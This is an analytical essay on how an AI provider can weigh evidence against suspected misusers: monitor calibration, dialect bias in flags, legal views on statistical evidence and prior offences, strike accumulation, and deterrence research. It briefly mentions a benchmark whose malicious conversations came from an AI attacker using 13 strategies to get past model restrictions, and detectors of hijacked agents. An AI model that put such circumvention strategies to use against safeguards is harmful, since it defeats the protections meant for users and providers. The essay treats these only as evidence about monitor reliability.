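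The provider can prevent much of this by giving harmless requests the right weight. Misusers also ask about recipes, so a conversation about them has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the total. Conduct that misusers seldom show, such as accepting a refusal or giving an explanation that fits everything that follows, deserves more weight. The absence of a signal expected from misusers also lowers the probability. In the worked example, a user who has reworded a request and asked for operational detail has a 28.6% chance of being a misuser, which falls to 16.8% if the conversation ends without the user naming a target. The provider can also use CUSUM, a method from factory quality control that keeps the running total from falling below zero, so that years of good behaviour cannot cancel out a sudden run of bad signs.

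### Why a model's score is not a probability

Suppose a language model used as a monitor gives a conversation a score of 90%. The provider can treat that score as a probability only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the conversations it scores at 90% are harmful. A monitor can be good at ranking conversations from least to most suspicious and still be badly calibrated.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven collections. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Overconfidence isn't limited to small, older models like these. In *PreAct-Bench*, most models, including GPT-5.4, gave extreme ratings where human judgments were spread fairly evenly. Specialised monitors can be overconfident too. *Safety Reconstructed*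 (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate monitors it tested but had less reliable confidence scores. Qwen3Guard in particular was more often wrong while over 90% confident.

A common correction is temperature scaling. The provider takes the logarithm of each score's odds and divides it by a single number, chosen by checking scores against labelled examples. If the number is 2, a score of 99% becomes about 91%. In Hu's tests, this shrank the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It did not change which items a model flagged or how it ranked them, so it brings scores closer to the monitor's actual accuracy but does not help the monitor tell users apart.

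Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on the share of harmful cases in the data used to calibrate it. In a collection that is half harmful, a correct score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and since the starting odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 9. Among the 10 million users in the worked example, the same score means a chance of about 0.09% that a user is guilty. A provider that calibrates its monitor on a balanced test set and then reads this score as the chance of guilt will overestimate that chance by a factor of about a thousand.

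*Conf-Guard* (2026) applies conformal methods to conversations of several turns. These methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new cases within a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the examples. An AI attacker with 13 strategies for getting past a model's restrictions produced the benchmark's malicious conversations, and determined people may behave differently.

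### Where the numbers could come from

The easiest number to estimate is how often innocent users show a signal, such as rewording a request after a refusal. If only one user in 10,000 is a misuser, almost everyone in a random sample is innocent, so the provider can count how many people in the sample show the signal without judging anyone's intent. Measuring the rate among real users matters because it can differ from the rate on a test set. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a detector of AI-written text with thresholds set to flag 1% of human writing in a benchmark. On web pages from before AI text was common, the detector wrongly flagged more than 1%. Its mistakes were concentrated on particular websites, probably because it reacted to their page templates.

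Random samples are much less useful for rare errors. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety filter and found no false positives in three of six categories of harm. But it had only 115 to 118 harmless English cases in each, so the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of real messages were harmful, only one flag in five would be correct. In the worked example, only one innocent user in a million shows all three signals, so the provider could check that figure only by investigating the people it flagged.

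A random sample of users is almost useless for learning how misusers behave, since 10,000 users would include about one misuser. The provider could instead use labelled conversations in which actors or AI models play misusers, but these may differ from real misuse in ways unrelated to intent. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) trained classifiers that separated attacks from other conversations almost perfectly, but found that most of this success came from counting the turns. A smaller signal remained after they removed the count. A provider that relied on the original result would have treated long conversations as suspicious.

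Investigations of real accounts give better evidence of intent, but only about misusers whom the provider noticed. If investigators investigate an account only when the user has reworded a refused request, they will miss every misuser who never does this, and the provider will conclude that 100% of misusers reword refused requests instead of 80%. Jung and colleagues had a similar problem. They labelled likely attackers by their share of failed connections, then tested a program that looked for the same thing, and they called their argument "nearly circular". To reduce this bias, a provider can also investigate some accounts that no monitor flagged, and use leads from outside, such as reports from victims or banks.

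Successful appeals reveal false positives that a provider would otherwise miss. One of the sites in the port-scan study found its wrongly blocked computers mainly through complaints to its help desk. But many people don't appeal, especially if they can open another account or don't write the provider's language well, and some misusers will appeal with a convincing lie. The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor estimate of the number of mistakes.

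The base rate is the most uncertain figure because nobody can count the misusers who are never caught, so a provider should work with a range of estimates. If the example had 100 misusers instead of 1,000, the three signals together would give a probability of 67%. With 10,000 misusers, they would give 99.5%. If the decision would change depending on which plausible base rate is used, the provider needs better evidence about the individual user.

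### Unequal errors

A likelihood ratio is an average over all users, and it can be badly wrong for a particular group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the best-known evidence. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data, who called fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect.

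Recent studies still find this problem. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity model and found a higher false-positive rate for African American English at almost every threshold, so raising the threshold would not have made the errors equal. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examined safety filters for image generators in five English dialects. One filter blocked too many harmless prompts in Chicano English, with a gap of 28 percentage points, while Indian English showed almost no gap. Adding a comparable number of typing errors did not reproduce the effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain it. Both studies covered offensive or sexual content rather than intent, but a monitor would infer intent from the same kinds of text.

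Small differences in how often groups of users show each signal multiply when a provider combines signals. Suppose a tenth of the users in the worked example write in a dialect or second language that the model often misunderstands. Suppose also that innocent users in this group show each signal twice as often as other innocent users, but that misuse is no more common in the group. Eight innocent users in the group would then show all three signals, whereas the provider would expect one from the average rates. A user in the group who showed all three signals would have a 71% chance of being a misuser, but the provider would still calculate 95%.

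*SITO* tested a filter that wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless texts written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those written in English. But the rate was only 0.8% for harmless texts translated from English into Ukrainian, and all the errors on original Ukrainian texts came from harmless cases that differed from harmful ones by only a few words. The difficulty of those cases is more likely to explain the higher rate than the language is, so a provider comparing languages should test equally difficult texts in each.

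For professions the evidence is less direct. The detector of hijacked agents with an AUC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of harmless cases chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. Security testers and toxicologists produce hard cases like these in their daily work. Jung and colleagues saw something similar at one site, where the program wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently innocent computers. That rate was close to the target of 1%, but 29 of the 33 were computers with unusual jobs, either web crawlers, which visit many addresses to index them, or proxies, which pass on traffic for many people.

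A provider can use different rates for a profession it has verified, so that a security firm's requests for operational detail count for less. It shouldn't do this for a profession that a user merely claims, because misusers would claim it too. Estimating a separate rate for a dialect would require the provider to sort its users by how they write. It seems better to find out which signal causes the difference and repair or drop it. Hiding users' names from the monitor won't solve the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which models spoke fairly positively of African Americans when told someone's race, but still made negative judgments when only dialect suggested the person's race.

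### Can a probability justify blame?

Even if the provider has corrected for all of this and the 95% is accurate, many philosophers and lawyers would still object to punishing someone on that basis.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines two men who independently shoot at a third, Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell who fired it. There is a 95% chance that Tice did, and in a survey Thomson cites, over two thirds of the judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or lower. Yet most people would be uncomfortable convicting Tice of murder. Thomson argues that the evidence has no suitable causal connection with the claim that Tice fired the fatal pellet, so a jury that convicted him would be right only by luck. Eyewitness testimony may be less reliable than the statistical evidence, but when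 it is correct, the event itself caused the witness to see what they report.

The signals in a chat history are better evidence than the count of pellets, because an intention to break into a neighbour's router would explain why a user names the router and asks for settings. The base rate and facts about the account, such as its country or age, may change the probability, but this user's plans did not cause them. The signals also have a limit, because ten of the 210 users who show all three in the worked example are innocent, and the score does not distinguish them from the other 200.

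Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, put the objection in terms of what the court would have done if the accused were innocent. A finding is sensitive if the court would probably not have made that finding if it were false. If a thousand people are in a stadium and only ten bought tickets, a court that convicts John of gatecrashing merely because he was there has a 99% chance of being right. But the finding is not sensitive, because the court would also have convicted him if he had bought a ticket.

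By this test, flagging an ordinary user for all three signals is fairly sensitive, because an innocent one would very rarely show them. Flagging a security tester for them is much less sensitive, because a tester with a client's permission would have sent the same messages. Flagging someone for the country they connect from isn't sensitive at all.

Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children, and argue that anyone would prefer the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if its findings had a weaker claim to be knowledge. They distrust statistics because convicting people on that basis weakens deterrence. If John knows that the court will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, the law gives him no reason to buy one. A provider that penalised people for their country or profession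 would weaken deterrence in the same way, because good behaviour would not protect them.

Michael Pardo argues that the law should care about a related property called safety, which means roughly that a finding could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, supports the view of Enoch and colleagues that objections based on knowledge rather than accuracy do not straightforwardly show that statistical evidence is insufficient for legal responsibility.

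A provider doesn't have to settle this before it acts, because many of its responses don't involve blaming anyone. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can justify precautions, such as avoiding the sandwiches from a deli with a questionable record. Rerouting a request, asking what the user is working on or opening an account for review can be similar precautions. Enoch and colleagues leave open whether blame is different and has to rest on knowledge. If it does, a provider needs more than a score to ban a user for intending harm.

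The reply has limits, because a precaution can still be unfair. A user who gets a weaker model every week because of their dialect is harmed, even if nobody accuses them of anything. A permanent ban treats the user as someone who broke the rules, so it is not a precaution even if it is called one. Before blaming anyone, a reviewer should look for what the score leaves out: whose router it was, whether the tester had a client, and what the user said when asked. At an hour per history, one person could do this for all 210 users in about five weeks.

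## How much earlier violations should count

Before deciding what to do about a suspicious user, a reviewer will usually check whether the account has any strikes. The reviewer may treat a strike as evidence of what the user intends now, which affects whether the provider finds a new violation at all. Or the reviewer may already be sure of the new violation and penalize it more heavily because of the old one. Criminal courts have separate rules for these two uses, but a provider can easily mix them up.

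### What a record can prove

In US federal courts, Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars prosecutors from using a defendant's other crimes to argue that the defendant has a bad character and therefore probably committed this crime too. They may use the same evidence for other purposes, such as proving intent, knowledge or the absence of a mistake. Imwinkelried, in *Admitting Evidence of an Accused's Uncharged Misconduct*, gives two reasons for the ban. Jurors considering a defendant's character may convict because of the past, even if they doubt the present charge. They may also give the past too much weight as evidence, since most psychological studies find that general character poorly predicts what someone does on a particular occasion.

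Reviewers can make both mistakes. A reviewer who sees two strikes for phishing will read a request for a login page differently from one who sees no violations, although an honest shop owner might send the same request.

The doctrine of chances lets a prosecutor argue that repeated events are unlikely to be a coincidence, instead of arguing from the accused's character. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, illustrated it with two men hunting. If a bullet from B's gun whistles past A's head, A may accept that B tripped. If a second bullet does the same and a third hits A, A will conclude that B is shooting at him. According to Imwinkelried, the events must be similar and must have happened to the accused more often than they would to a typical innocent person.

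A reviewer should compare a user's repeated violations with how often innocent people in the same position make the same mistake. Suppose a user uploads a list of other people's passwords for the third time and again says it was the wrong file. That is hard to believe of most users, but a technician who resets accounts all day might attach such a list by mistake several times a year.

Lawyers disagree about whether this doctrine differs from judging character. The Oregon Supreme Court's *State v. Skillicorn* (2021) allows arguments about how improbable a run of events is, but makes no exception for arguments about a person's tendencies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2019), which proposes changes to the federal rules, accepted that the two kinds of argument can be bound up together. *Correcting Federal Rule of Evidence 404* (Bavli, 2024) calls the doctrine a "uniquely probative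 form of character evidence". In the Utah Supreme Court's *State v. Green* (2023), prosecutors had used it to introduce testimony from six women who each accused the same man. According to Midpage's summary, the court abandoned the doctrine but found most of the disputed evidence admissible under the ordinary rules and upheld the convictions.

A more practical reason for a provider to be cautious is that many innocent causes of flags recur, as with the novelist or a user whose dialect the monitor misreads. Wigmore's argument works because a man who trips once is unlikely to trip twice more at the same moment, but three flags with the same innocent cause are hardly more of a coincidence than one.

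Providers could benefit from copying a recent change to Rule 404(b). Since December 2020, prosecutors who want to use evidence of a defendant's other acts have had to state in writing, normally before trial, the permitted purpose of the evidence and the reasoning behind it. A reviewer who counts an earlier violation could record the same two things in the case file. For example, "The earlier warning shows that the user knew this page would collect passwords" states a purpose that someone can check, unlike "The user is a repeat offender."

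### Counting the same violation twice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider warns users for a first violation and suspends them for a second, and wants to be 90% sure of bad intent before doing either. In March it warned a user for asking how to read a former partner's email. In May the same user asks how to get into a phone without the passcode. From the May request alone, the reviewer puts the chance of bad intent at 60%. If the March violation has a likelihood ratio of 8, the chance rises to 92%.

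| How the reviewer uses the March violation | Chance of bad intent in May | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60% | No penalty |
| Only to increase the penalty | 60% | No penalty, because there is no new violation to punish |
| Only as evidence | 92% | Warning |
| Both ways | 92% | Suspension |

In the last row, the March violation is the reason an ambiguous request is judged a violation, and also the reason the penalty is a suspension instead of a warning. If the March warning was a mistake, both of these later decisions are mistakes too.

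It can be fair to use a record both to establish intent and to set the penalty. A criminal court may hear about an earlier crime as evidence of intent and consider it again at sentencing. A sensible rule for a provider is that a strike should not increase the penalty if the reviewer needed it to establish the new violation. If the user had written in May that the phone belonged to the former partner, the request might have been enough to establish the violation without the March warning. The provider could then suspend the user because of that warning without counting it twice.

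An earlier violation can count a third time by making later violations more likely to be detected. Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, shows that US agencies concentrate their inspections on companies that have broken the law before, so those companies are more likely to get caught again. Anthropic's more sensitive filters for people who repeatedly break its rules could have the same effect. A user subject to these filters will collect more flags for the same behaviour, so the provider should not read the increase as a sign that the user's behaviour is getting worse.

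### Reasons for a heavier penalty

Even when the new violation is certain, it isn't obvious why an old one should make the penalty heavier. Dana gives the example of a company that illegally dumps waste in the ocean. The waste does the same harm whether it is the company's first offence or its tenth.

One answer is that people are more to blame if they have already been warned. Lee (2008), in *Recidivism as Omission*, argues that a conviction creates a close relationship between the offender and the state, which gives the offender a duty to rearrange their life to avoid further crime. The extra punishment is for failing to do so, not for defiance or bad character. *Play Fair with Recidivists* (2012) builds on Lee by treating the criminal law as a cooperative practice in which reoffending is itself a kind of offence. *Assessing the compatibility of the recidivist sentencing premium with retributivism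 in sentencing* finds a simpler version most plausible: people who have experienced punishment and decide to reoffend are more culpable.

The main objection is that people may have little choice about reoffending. Bowers (2021), in *What If Nothing Works?*, describes someone whom courts punish repeatedly for jumping subway turnstiles, until the sentences reach months in jail. At some point, such a record may be a sign of need. *The Paradox of Recidivism* lists ways a conviction itself makes it harder to live lawfully, including stigma in job applications and barriers to housing. Lee accepts that the state also has duties and may share the blame.

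An AI provider has a much more limited relationship with its users, and can expect them only to read a warning and stop doing what it describes. It can also create the problem Bowers describes, because a security tester whose account has stricter filters will get more refusals, reword more requests and collect more flags. Verified access for security work would help the tester more than a longer suspension.

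The legal philosopher Andrew von Hirsch starts from the first offence instead. He argues that anyone can have a lapse, so a first offender deserves some leniency. The leniency shrinks with each new conviction until it runs out, and after that every offence gets the full penalty. The criminologist Julian Roberts goes further and argues that reoffending after earlier convictions increases blame, so a record can still matter once the leniency has gone. But it is hard to see why every first offender should get leniency, since some first offences are not lapses. The fraudster from the earlier sections, for example, planned a bank fraud for two weeks.

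Another reason to count earlier violations is that they help predict future ones. But increasing a penalty for this reason punishes people for what they might do, and the prediction can be wrong. The Sentencing Project's *Re-Punished for the Past* (2026) finds little evidence that longer sentences for people with records make the public safer, and says the practice increases sentences even more for African Americans. A provider can respond to risk more fairly with restrictions that it lifts when the risk falls.

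Some scholars, including George Fletcher, have argued that a record should not increase punishment at all. The offender has already served the sentence for the earlier crime, and adding to the sentence for the next crime punishes them for the earlier one again. *Play Fair with Recidivists* concedes that logic favors this view but says it would go against what most people think. The objection is strongest when the provider has already suspended the user for the earlier violation, and weaker when the provider only sent a warning, because a warned user has lost nothing and knows what will happen next time.

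For a provider, von Hirsch's view seems the best starting point. First violations often come from misunderstanding the rules, so leniency is appropriate unless the purpose was plainly harmful. Increasing the penalty once after a clear warning is also easy to justify. These arguments give much weaker support to a fifth or sixth increase for the same minor violation.

### How far a record can raise a penalty

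In *Solem v. Helm* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered how much a criminal record can add to a sentence. Jerry Helm had written a bad cheque for $100, a crime that usually carried at most five years in prison. Because he had six earlier felony convictions, all nonviolent, a South Dakota court sentenced him to life without parole. The Supreme Court struck down the sentence by five votes to four. It weighed the seriousness of the crime against the harshness of the penalty, and compared the sentence with those for other crimes in South Dakota and for the same crime elsewhere.

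*Ewing v. California* (2003) went the other way, also by five votes to four. Gary Ewing had stolen three golf clubs worth $399 each, and his earlier convictions included burglaries and a robbery. California's three-strikes law gave him 25 years to life. Three justices in the majority weighed his record along with the theft and found the sentence was not grossly disproportionate. The other two thought the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment did not require sentences to be proportionate at all.

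Gross disproportion is a very permissive standard because a court applying it is deciding whether to overrule a legislature. A provider writes its own penalties and should hold itself to a stricter standard, but it can still use the comparisons in *Solem*. If a user's third strike is for asking an image generator for a crucified pope, and the penalty is the same permanent ban that someone else received for planning a fraud, nearly all of that penalty is for the user's earlier violations. Helm's case also differed from Ewing's because Helm had no prospect of parole. Similarly, a ban that no one will ever reconsider should require a more serious violation than one that the user can ask the provider to lift after a year.

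### The economics of rising penalties

Economists have found it surprisingly hard to explain why penalties should rise with each offence. One explanation, from Polinsky and Shavell's *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (1998), is that rising penalties deter people who don't yet have a record, because a first conviction brings a penalty now and a higher one for any later offence. But Dana points out a drawback, which Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge. The lower penalty for first offences also applies to people who first offend late, when a record can no longer hurt them much. There is no general reason to expect the benefit to outweigh this drawback.

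Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, a person has two chances to commit an offence, and the state cannot take more in fines than the person owns. It wants to deter everyone while catching as few people as possible, because catching them is expensive. Suppose the person owns 100 and gains 10 from each offence. Emons's conditions then give these results:

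| Fine for the first offence | Fine for the second offence | Chance of being caught that deters everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 25% |
| 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 11% |

Moving the whole fine to the first offence works best because people pay the second fine only if they have already paid the first. With a fine of 100, almost nobody risks a first offence, so it doesn't matter that the second one carries no fine.

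An account is a similar fixed budget, because a provider that has banned someone has little left to take away. Taken literally, Emons's result would favour a ban for every first violation, but his model includes no innocent people and no accidental violations. When Emons added accidents in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (2007), falling penalties were best only if the gain from the offence was small. If the gain was large, rising penalties were best, because an honest person who slips once then loses less, which makes honesty more attractive.

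Other results depend on whether offenders or the authorities learn faster. Dana argues that if known offenders are easier to catch, a constant penalty becomes a stronger deterrent with each offence. If the chance of getting caught rises from 1% to 10%, the expected cost of a $1,000 fine rises from $10 to $100. Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, shows that rising penalties can be best if offenders learn to avoid detection faster than the authorities learn to find them. Both happen on AI services, where providers watch flagged accounts more closely and misusers learn which wording gets through.

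### Rising penalties as protection for the innocent

*Punishing repeat offenders more severely* (Chu, Hu and Huang, 2000) gives the explanation that suits providers best. It takes into account the harm of convicting innocent people. A court is less likely to convict the same innocent person twice than once, so the state can deter offenders just as well, and harm innocent people less, by lowering the penalty for a first offence and raising it for a second.

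In an invented example, a provider punishes misuse by suspending users for a number of days, and it has two periods in which to catch misusers. In each period it catches half of all misusers and wrongly suspends 1% of innocent users. On average, a misuser who breaks the rules in both periods receives 0.75 first suspensions and 0.25 second suspensions, while an innocent user receives 0.0199 and 0.0001.

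| Penalties | First suspension | Second suspension | Average for a misuser | Average for an innocent user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days | 0.200 days |
| Rising | 9 days | 13 days | 10 days | 0.180 days |
| Falling | 13.3 days | None | 10 days | 0.265 days |

The misuser faces the same average penalty in each case, but rising penalties reduce the harm to innocent users by about a tenth. Mungan notes that Chu and colleagues compared rising penalties only with constant ones. In this example, falling penalties are worse for innocent users than constant or rising ones.

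The protection also lowers the average penalty for someone who intends to break the rules only once, from 5 days to 4.5. This matters for misuse in which one answer is enough. Dana adds that the argument supports a large step between the first and second offence, but hardly any increase after that. A shopper might once leave a store with goods that someone else had put in their bag, but this explanation is already very unlikely the second time, so a third time adds little evidence.

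Most importantly for providers, the argument assumes that mistakes rarely happen to the same person twice. Suppose half of the users who are wrongly suspended in the first period are wrongly suspended again in the second, while the overall error rate stays at 1%. The average under rising penalties then returns to 0.200 days, and rising penalties lose their advantage. The rising penalties that Chu, Hu and Huang argue for therefore protect a shopper much better than a novelist or a security tester.

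### How innocent users collect strikes

Frequent use also makes repeated false flags more likely. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and the provider records every flag as a strike. An innocent user who has 500 conversations a year then has a 39% chance of getting at least one strike that year (1 − 0.999^500).

| Conversations a year | At least one strike | At least two | At least three |
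|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 96% | 88% |

A rule that bans users after three strikes would therefore ban 88% of innocent heavy users within a year. It would also fail among ordinary users. If the provider in the previous section's example had 10 million users with 500 conversations each, about 144,000 innocent people would reach three strikes. Even if all 1,000 misusers did too, they would make up less than 1% of those banned.

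These figures treat each mistake as independent. If the same number of mistakes all fell on a tenth of users, fewer users would get any wrong strikes, but 8.8% of all users would get at least three, six times as many as before. A provider that looked only at how many users had ever received a wrong strike would think things had improved.

### Expiry, rates and review

If strikes never expire, a user's count partly reflects how long they have used the service. If strikes expired after 90 days, about 0.03% of innocent users with 500 conversations a year would have three at any given time. More would reach three at some point during the year, but far fewer than 1.4%. Expiry also fits the reasons for counting strikes, because a warning from two years ago is weaker evidence of what someone intends today, and they may have forgotten it.

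If violations expire after, say, three months, a misuser can stay away that long and return with a clean record. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping confirmed serious violations for longer and by letting minor ones expire only after a period of actual use.

Letting strikes expire protects innocent heavy users much less. Even with a 90-day limit, 13% of innocent people with 5,000 conversations a year would have three current strikes. For heavy users, the provider should compare strikes with the amount of use. This monitor would be expected to flag an innocent user five times in 5,000 conversations. Five flags in 50 conversations would be a hundred times that rate. In a 1979 model that Emons summarises, Ariel Rubinstein similarly found that where people may break a rule by accident, the state can leave anyone with a "reasonable" record unpunished and still discourage deliberate offences.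 Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act also has online platforms consider violations as a proportion of a user's activity.

Since people who misuse an AI can lower their violation rate by adding harmless conversations, the rate should only help decide which accounts a reviewer opens. It should not excuse a confirmed violation.

Reviewing flags before recording strikes helps most. Suppose a person reads each flagged conversation and wrongly confirms one in 20 of the false flags. The share of innocent heavy users who reach three strikes in a year then falls from 88% to 0.2%, and the share of ordinary users falls to about three in a million. These figures assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent, but a reviewer who misunderstands security work will probably misunderstand it every time. For users with recurring flags, a second reviewer who knows the field would be worth the expense.

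With 10 million users, the provider would have about 5 million false flags a year to read. At five minutes each, reading them would take roughly 230 full-time reviewers. The provider could cut this work by three fifths by reading minor flags only when an account has at least two, provided that unread flags have no effect on the user. The reviewer should judge each flagged conversation before seeing the others or the account's strikes. Otherwise, two false flags can each make the other look more convincing.

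*Optimal sentencing with recurring crimes and adjudication errors* (Guerra and Nilssen, 2022) shows that, in a model of habitual offenders, the best sentence becomes shorter as the risk of error rises. A provider that cannot review cases carefully should therefore impose shorter suspensions and should never ban a user because of unreviewed flags.

### What counts as a second violation

A user who rewords a refused request nine times in ten minutes may collect ten flags. The flags should count as one violation, because the user was pursuing one goal and received no notice between attempts. Counting them as ten strikes would put the user straight at the top of the penalty ladder.

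American law has also had to settle when an offence counts as a repeat. Thomas Deal robbed six banks with a gun on six different dates, and one jury convicted him of all the robberies. The law set a much longer sentence for a "second or subsequent" gun conviction. In *Deal v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that five of the six convictions counted as repeats, which meant 105 years in prison for the gun offences alone. In 2018, Congress changed the law so that the longer sentence applies only to a crime committed after an earlier gun conviction has become final. The 2018 rule is the better model for a provider, because a later violation shows that a user ignored a warning only if the provider had already sent one.

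Proper notice names the rule, describes what the user did and reaches them before the next violation. A refusal does not count as notice, because the user learns from it only that the model won't answer. A company whose software sends hundreds of requests a minute also needs time to find the person responsible, so all violations before the company could reasonably act should count as one.

Under this rule, a first violation can still be serious. The fraudster's three conversations are one scheme and so count as one violation, but a provider could ban someone for it without any earlier strike. Volume can also make a single violation more serious. Someone who asks for 200 phishing emails before getting a warning has done something worse than someone who asks for one, even though neither has reoffended.

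Finally, an earlier violation should count when the new one resembles it. A user learns nothing about the rules on scraping websites from a warning about violent fiction, so a later scraping violation should normally start again at the bottom of the penalty ladder. The earlier warning is poor evidence of intent for the same reason. If the second violation is a slightly altered version of the first, such as a phishing page for a different bank, the provider can fairly treat it as a repeat.

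## Whether graduated penalties deter crime: the evidence

A provider that makes each penalty heavier than the last partly hopes that fear of the next one will stop users from misusing its AI. Researchers have tested this idea for decades on drunk drivers, speeding motorists and people on probation. They have much better evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty.

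### Certainty, speed and severity

Deterrence theory describes a penalty by its certainty (the chance that a violation leads to it), its speed and its severity. In the simplest economic model, which Gary Becker published in 1968, people weigh what they gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If people thought this way, a provider could make up for poor detection with harsher penalties.

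Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) suggests that graduated penalties don't deter crime. Studies consistently find that a greater police presence does, but lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reached a similar conclusion from research in economics. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. Certainty here means how likely people think they are to get caught, which may be far from the actual likelihood.

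One possible reason is that getting caught has consequences of its own, such as other people's disapproval, which hardly grow with the length of the sentence. Nagin discusses this in a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, where he explains why the effect of punishing quickly is hard to assess. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but people may reasonably want to get other punishments over with, as a user might with a week's suspension.

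*Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that most research neglects how the certainty, speed and severity of punishment interact. People have little reason to fear a severe penalty they never expect to receive, or a trivial one they are certain to receive. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, 2025) identifies 13 ways in which punishment can affect offending, of which five reduce it and eight increase it. The evidence for many of them is mixed.

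The most favourable recent findings concern focused deterrence, which combines enforcement with social services and help from the community. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, reviewed 50 evaluations and found 23% less crime on average. The reduction was 16% in the nine randomised trials, so the weaker designs may have exaggerated the benefit. Because these programmes offer help along with threats, nobody can say how much of the reduction comes from fear of punishment.

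### Why punished people often look worse

A penalty can reduce later offences without deterring anyone. A driver without a licence has fewer chances to speed, and a suspended user cannot misuse the suspended account. Criminologists call this incapacitation. They also distinguish general deterrence, which comes from the threat of a penalty, from specific deterrence, which comes from having experienced one. To tell whether a suspension deterred someone, a researcher has to look at what that person did after it ended.

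Researchers also need to compare offenders who received different penalties but were otherwise similar. *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* (Gehrsitz, 2017) looked at about 2 million people who had committed serious traffic offences in Germany, and found that those who lost their licences were more likely to offend again than those who kept them. The authorities suspend the worst drivers, so this difference doesn't show that suspensions make people drive worse. For the same reason, a provider can't measure the effect of its suspensions by comparing suspended users with everyone else.

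The best studies of whether heavier penalties reduce reoffending compare people just above and just below a sharp legal limit. Those just above it get a heavier penalty, but the two groups are otherwise nearly identical. If reoffending drops suddenly at the limit, the penalty is probably the cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

### Drunk driving in Washington State

In Washington State, a blood alcohol level above 0.08 counts as drunk driving, and a level above 0.15 counts as an aggravated offence with heavier penalties. Drivers can't choose between 0.079 and 0.081, so the limits make good natural experiments. In *Punishment and Deterrence*, Hansen (2014) used records of 512,964 breath tests. He counted drivers as reoffending if, within four years, the police tested them again or they refused a test.

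| Limit crossed | Drop in reoffending, all drivers | Drivers with no earlier test | Drivers with an earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 17.0% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 0.15 | 8.9% | 8.2% | 10.6% |

At 0.08, drivers receive a penalty and also face a heavier one next time, so either could explain the drop in reoffending. Crossing 0.15 makes only the present penalty heavier, because the law sets the same penalty for a second offence whichever kind the first one was. Fear of a heavier penalty next time therefore can't easily explain the 8.9% drop there. These drivers seem to have learned from experiencing a harsher penalty, but the effect was small relative to the increase. Penalties were about 74% heavier on average above 0.15, so reoffending fell by roughly 1% for every 10% increase in the penalty.

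Lost licences explain at most part of the early drop in reoffending at the 0.08 blood alcohol threshold. Reoffending there fell by 30% over the first two years, and over six years it was still down by 10% among drivers with no earlier test and 20% among the others. At the 0.15 threshold, the effect was close to zero at first and grew to about 10%, the opposite of what would happen if it came from lost licences keeping drivers off the road. Alcohol treatment might have helped reduce reoffending, since courts ordered more of it above 0.08, but Hansen found no strong evidence that other alcohol-related crimes fell.

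Some drivers may have become better at avoiding attention after drinking. But among drivers with an earlier test, those who crossed 0.08 were less likely to have another accident involving alcohol, so the roads became safer either way.

### Speeding tickets near Prague

In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) followed more than a million cars for several years using speed cameras in Říčany, a town just outside Prague. The cameras recorded every trip through their zones, whether or not the driver was speeding, so the data were not limited to drivers who were caught again. The police automatically sent a ticket if a car was going more than 14 km/h over the limit. Above a second threshold, the fine rose from about $40 to $85.

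After a ticket, the share of a car's trips above the speed limit fell from 30% to 20%, and the chance of another ticket fell by 70%. Drivers slowed down immediately and still hadn't gone back to their old habits two years later. Incapacitation did not cause these drops, because drivers kept their licences and drove as often as before.

The higher fine had no statistically significant extra effect on average. It made a difference only in conditions that favoured speeding, when the fastest drivers were most tempted to speed.

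These modest fines did not rise with the number of earlier tickets, yet they produced a much larger response than either of Hansen's steps. The studies measure different behaviour, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. A provider may get most of the benefit of graduated penalties from the first one, if users notice it and believe that another violation will bring another penalty.

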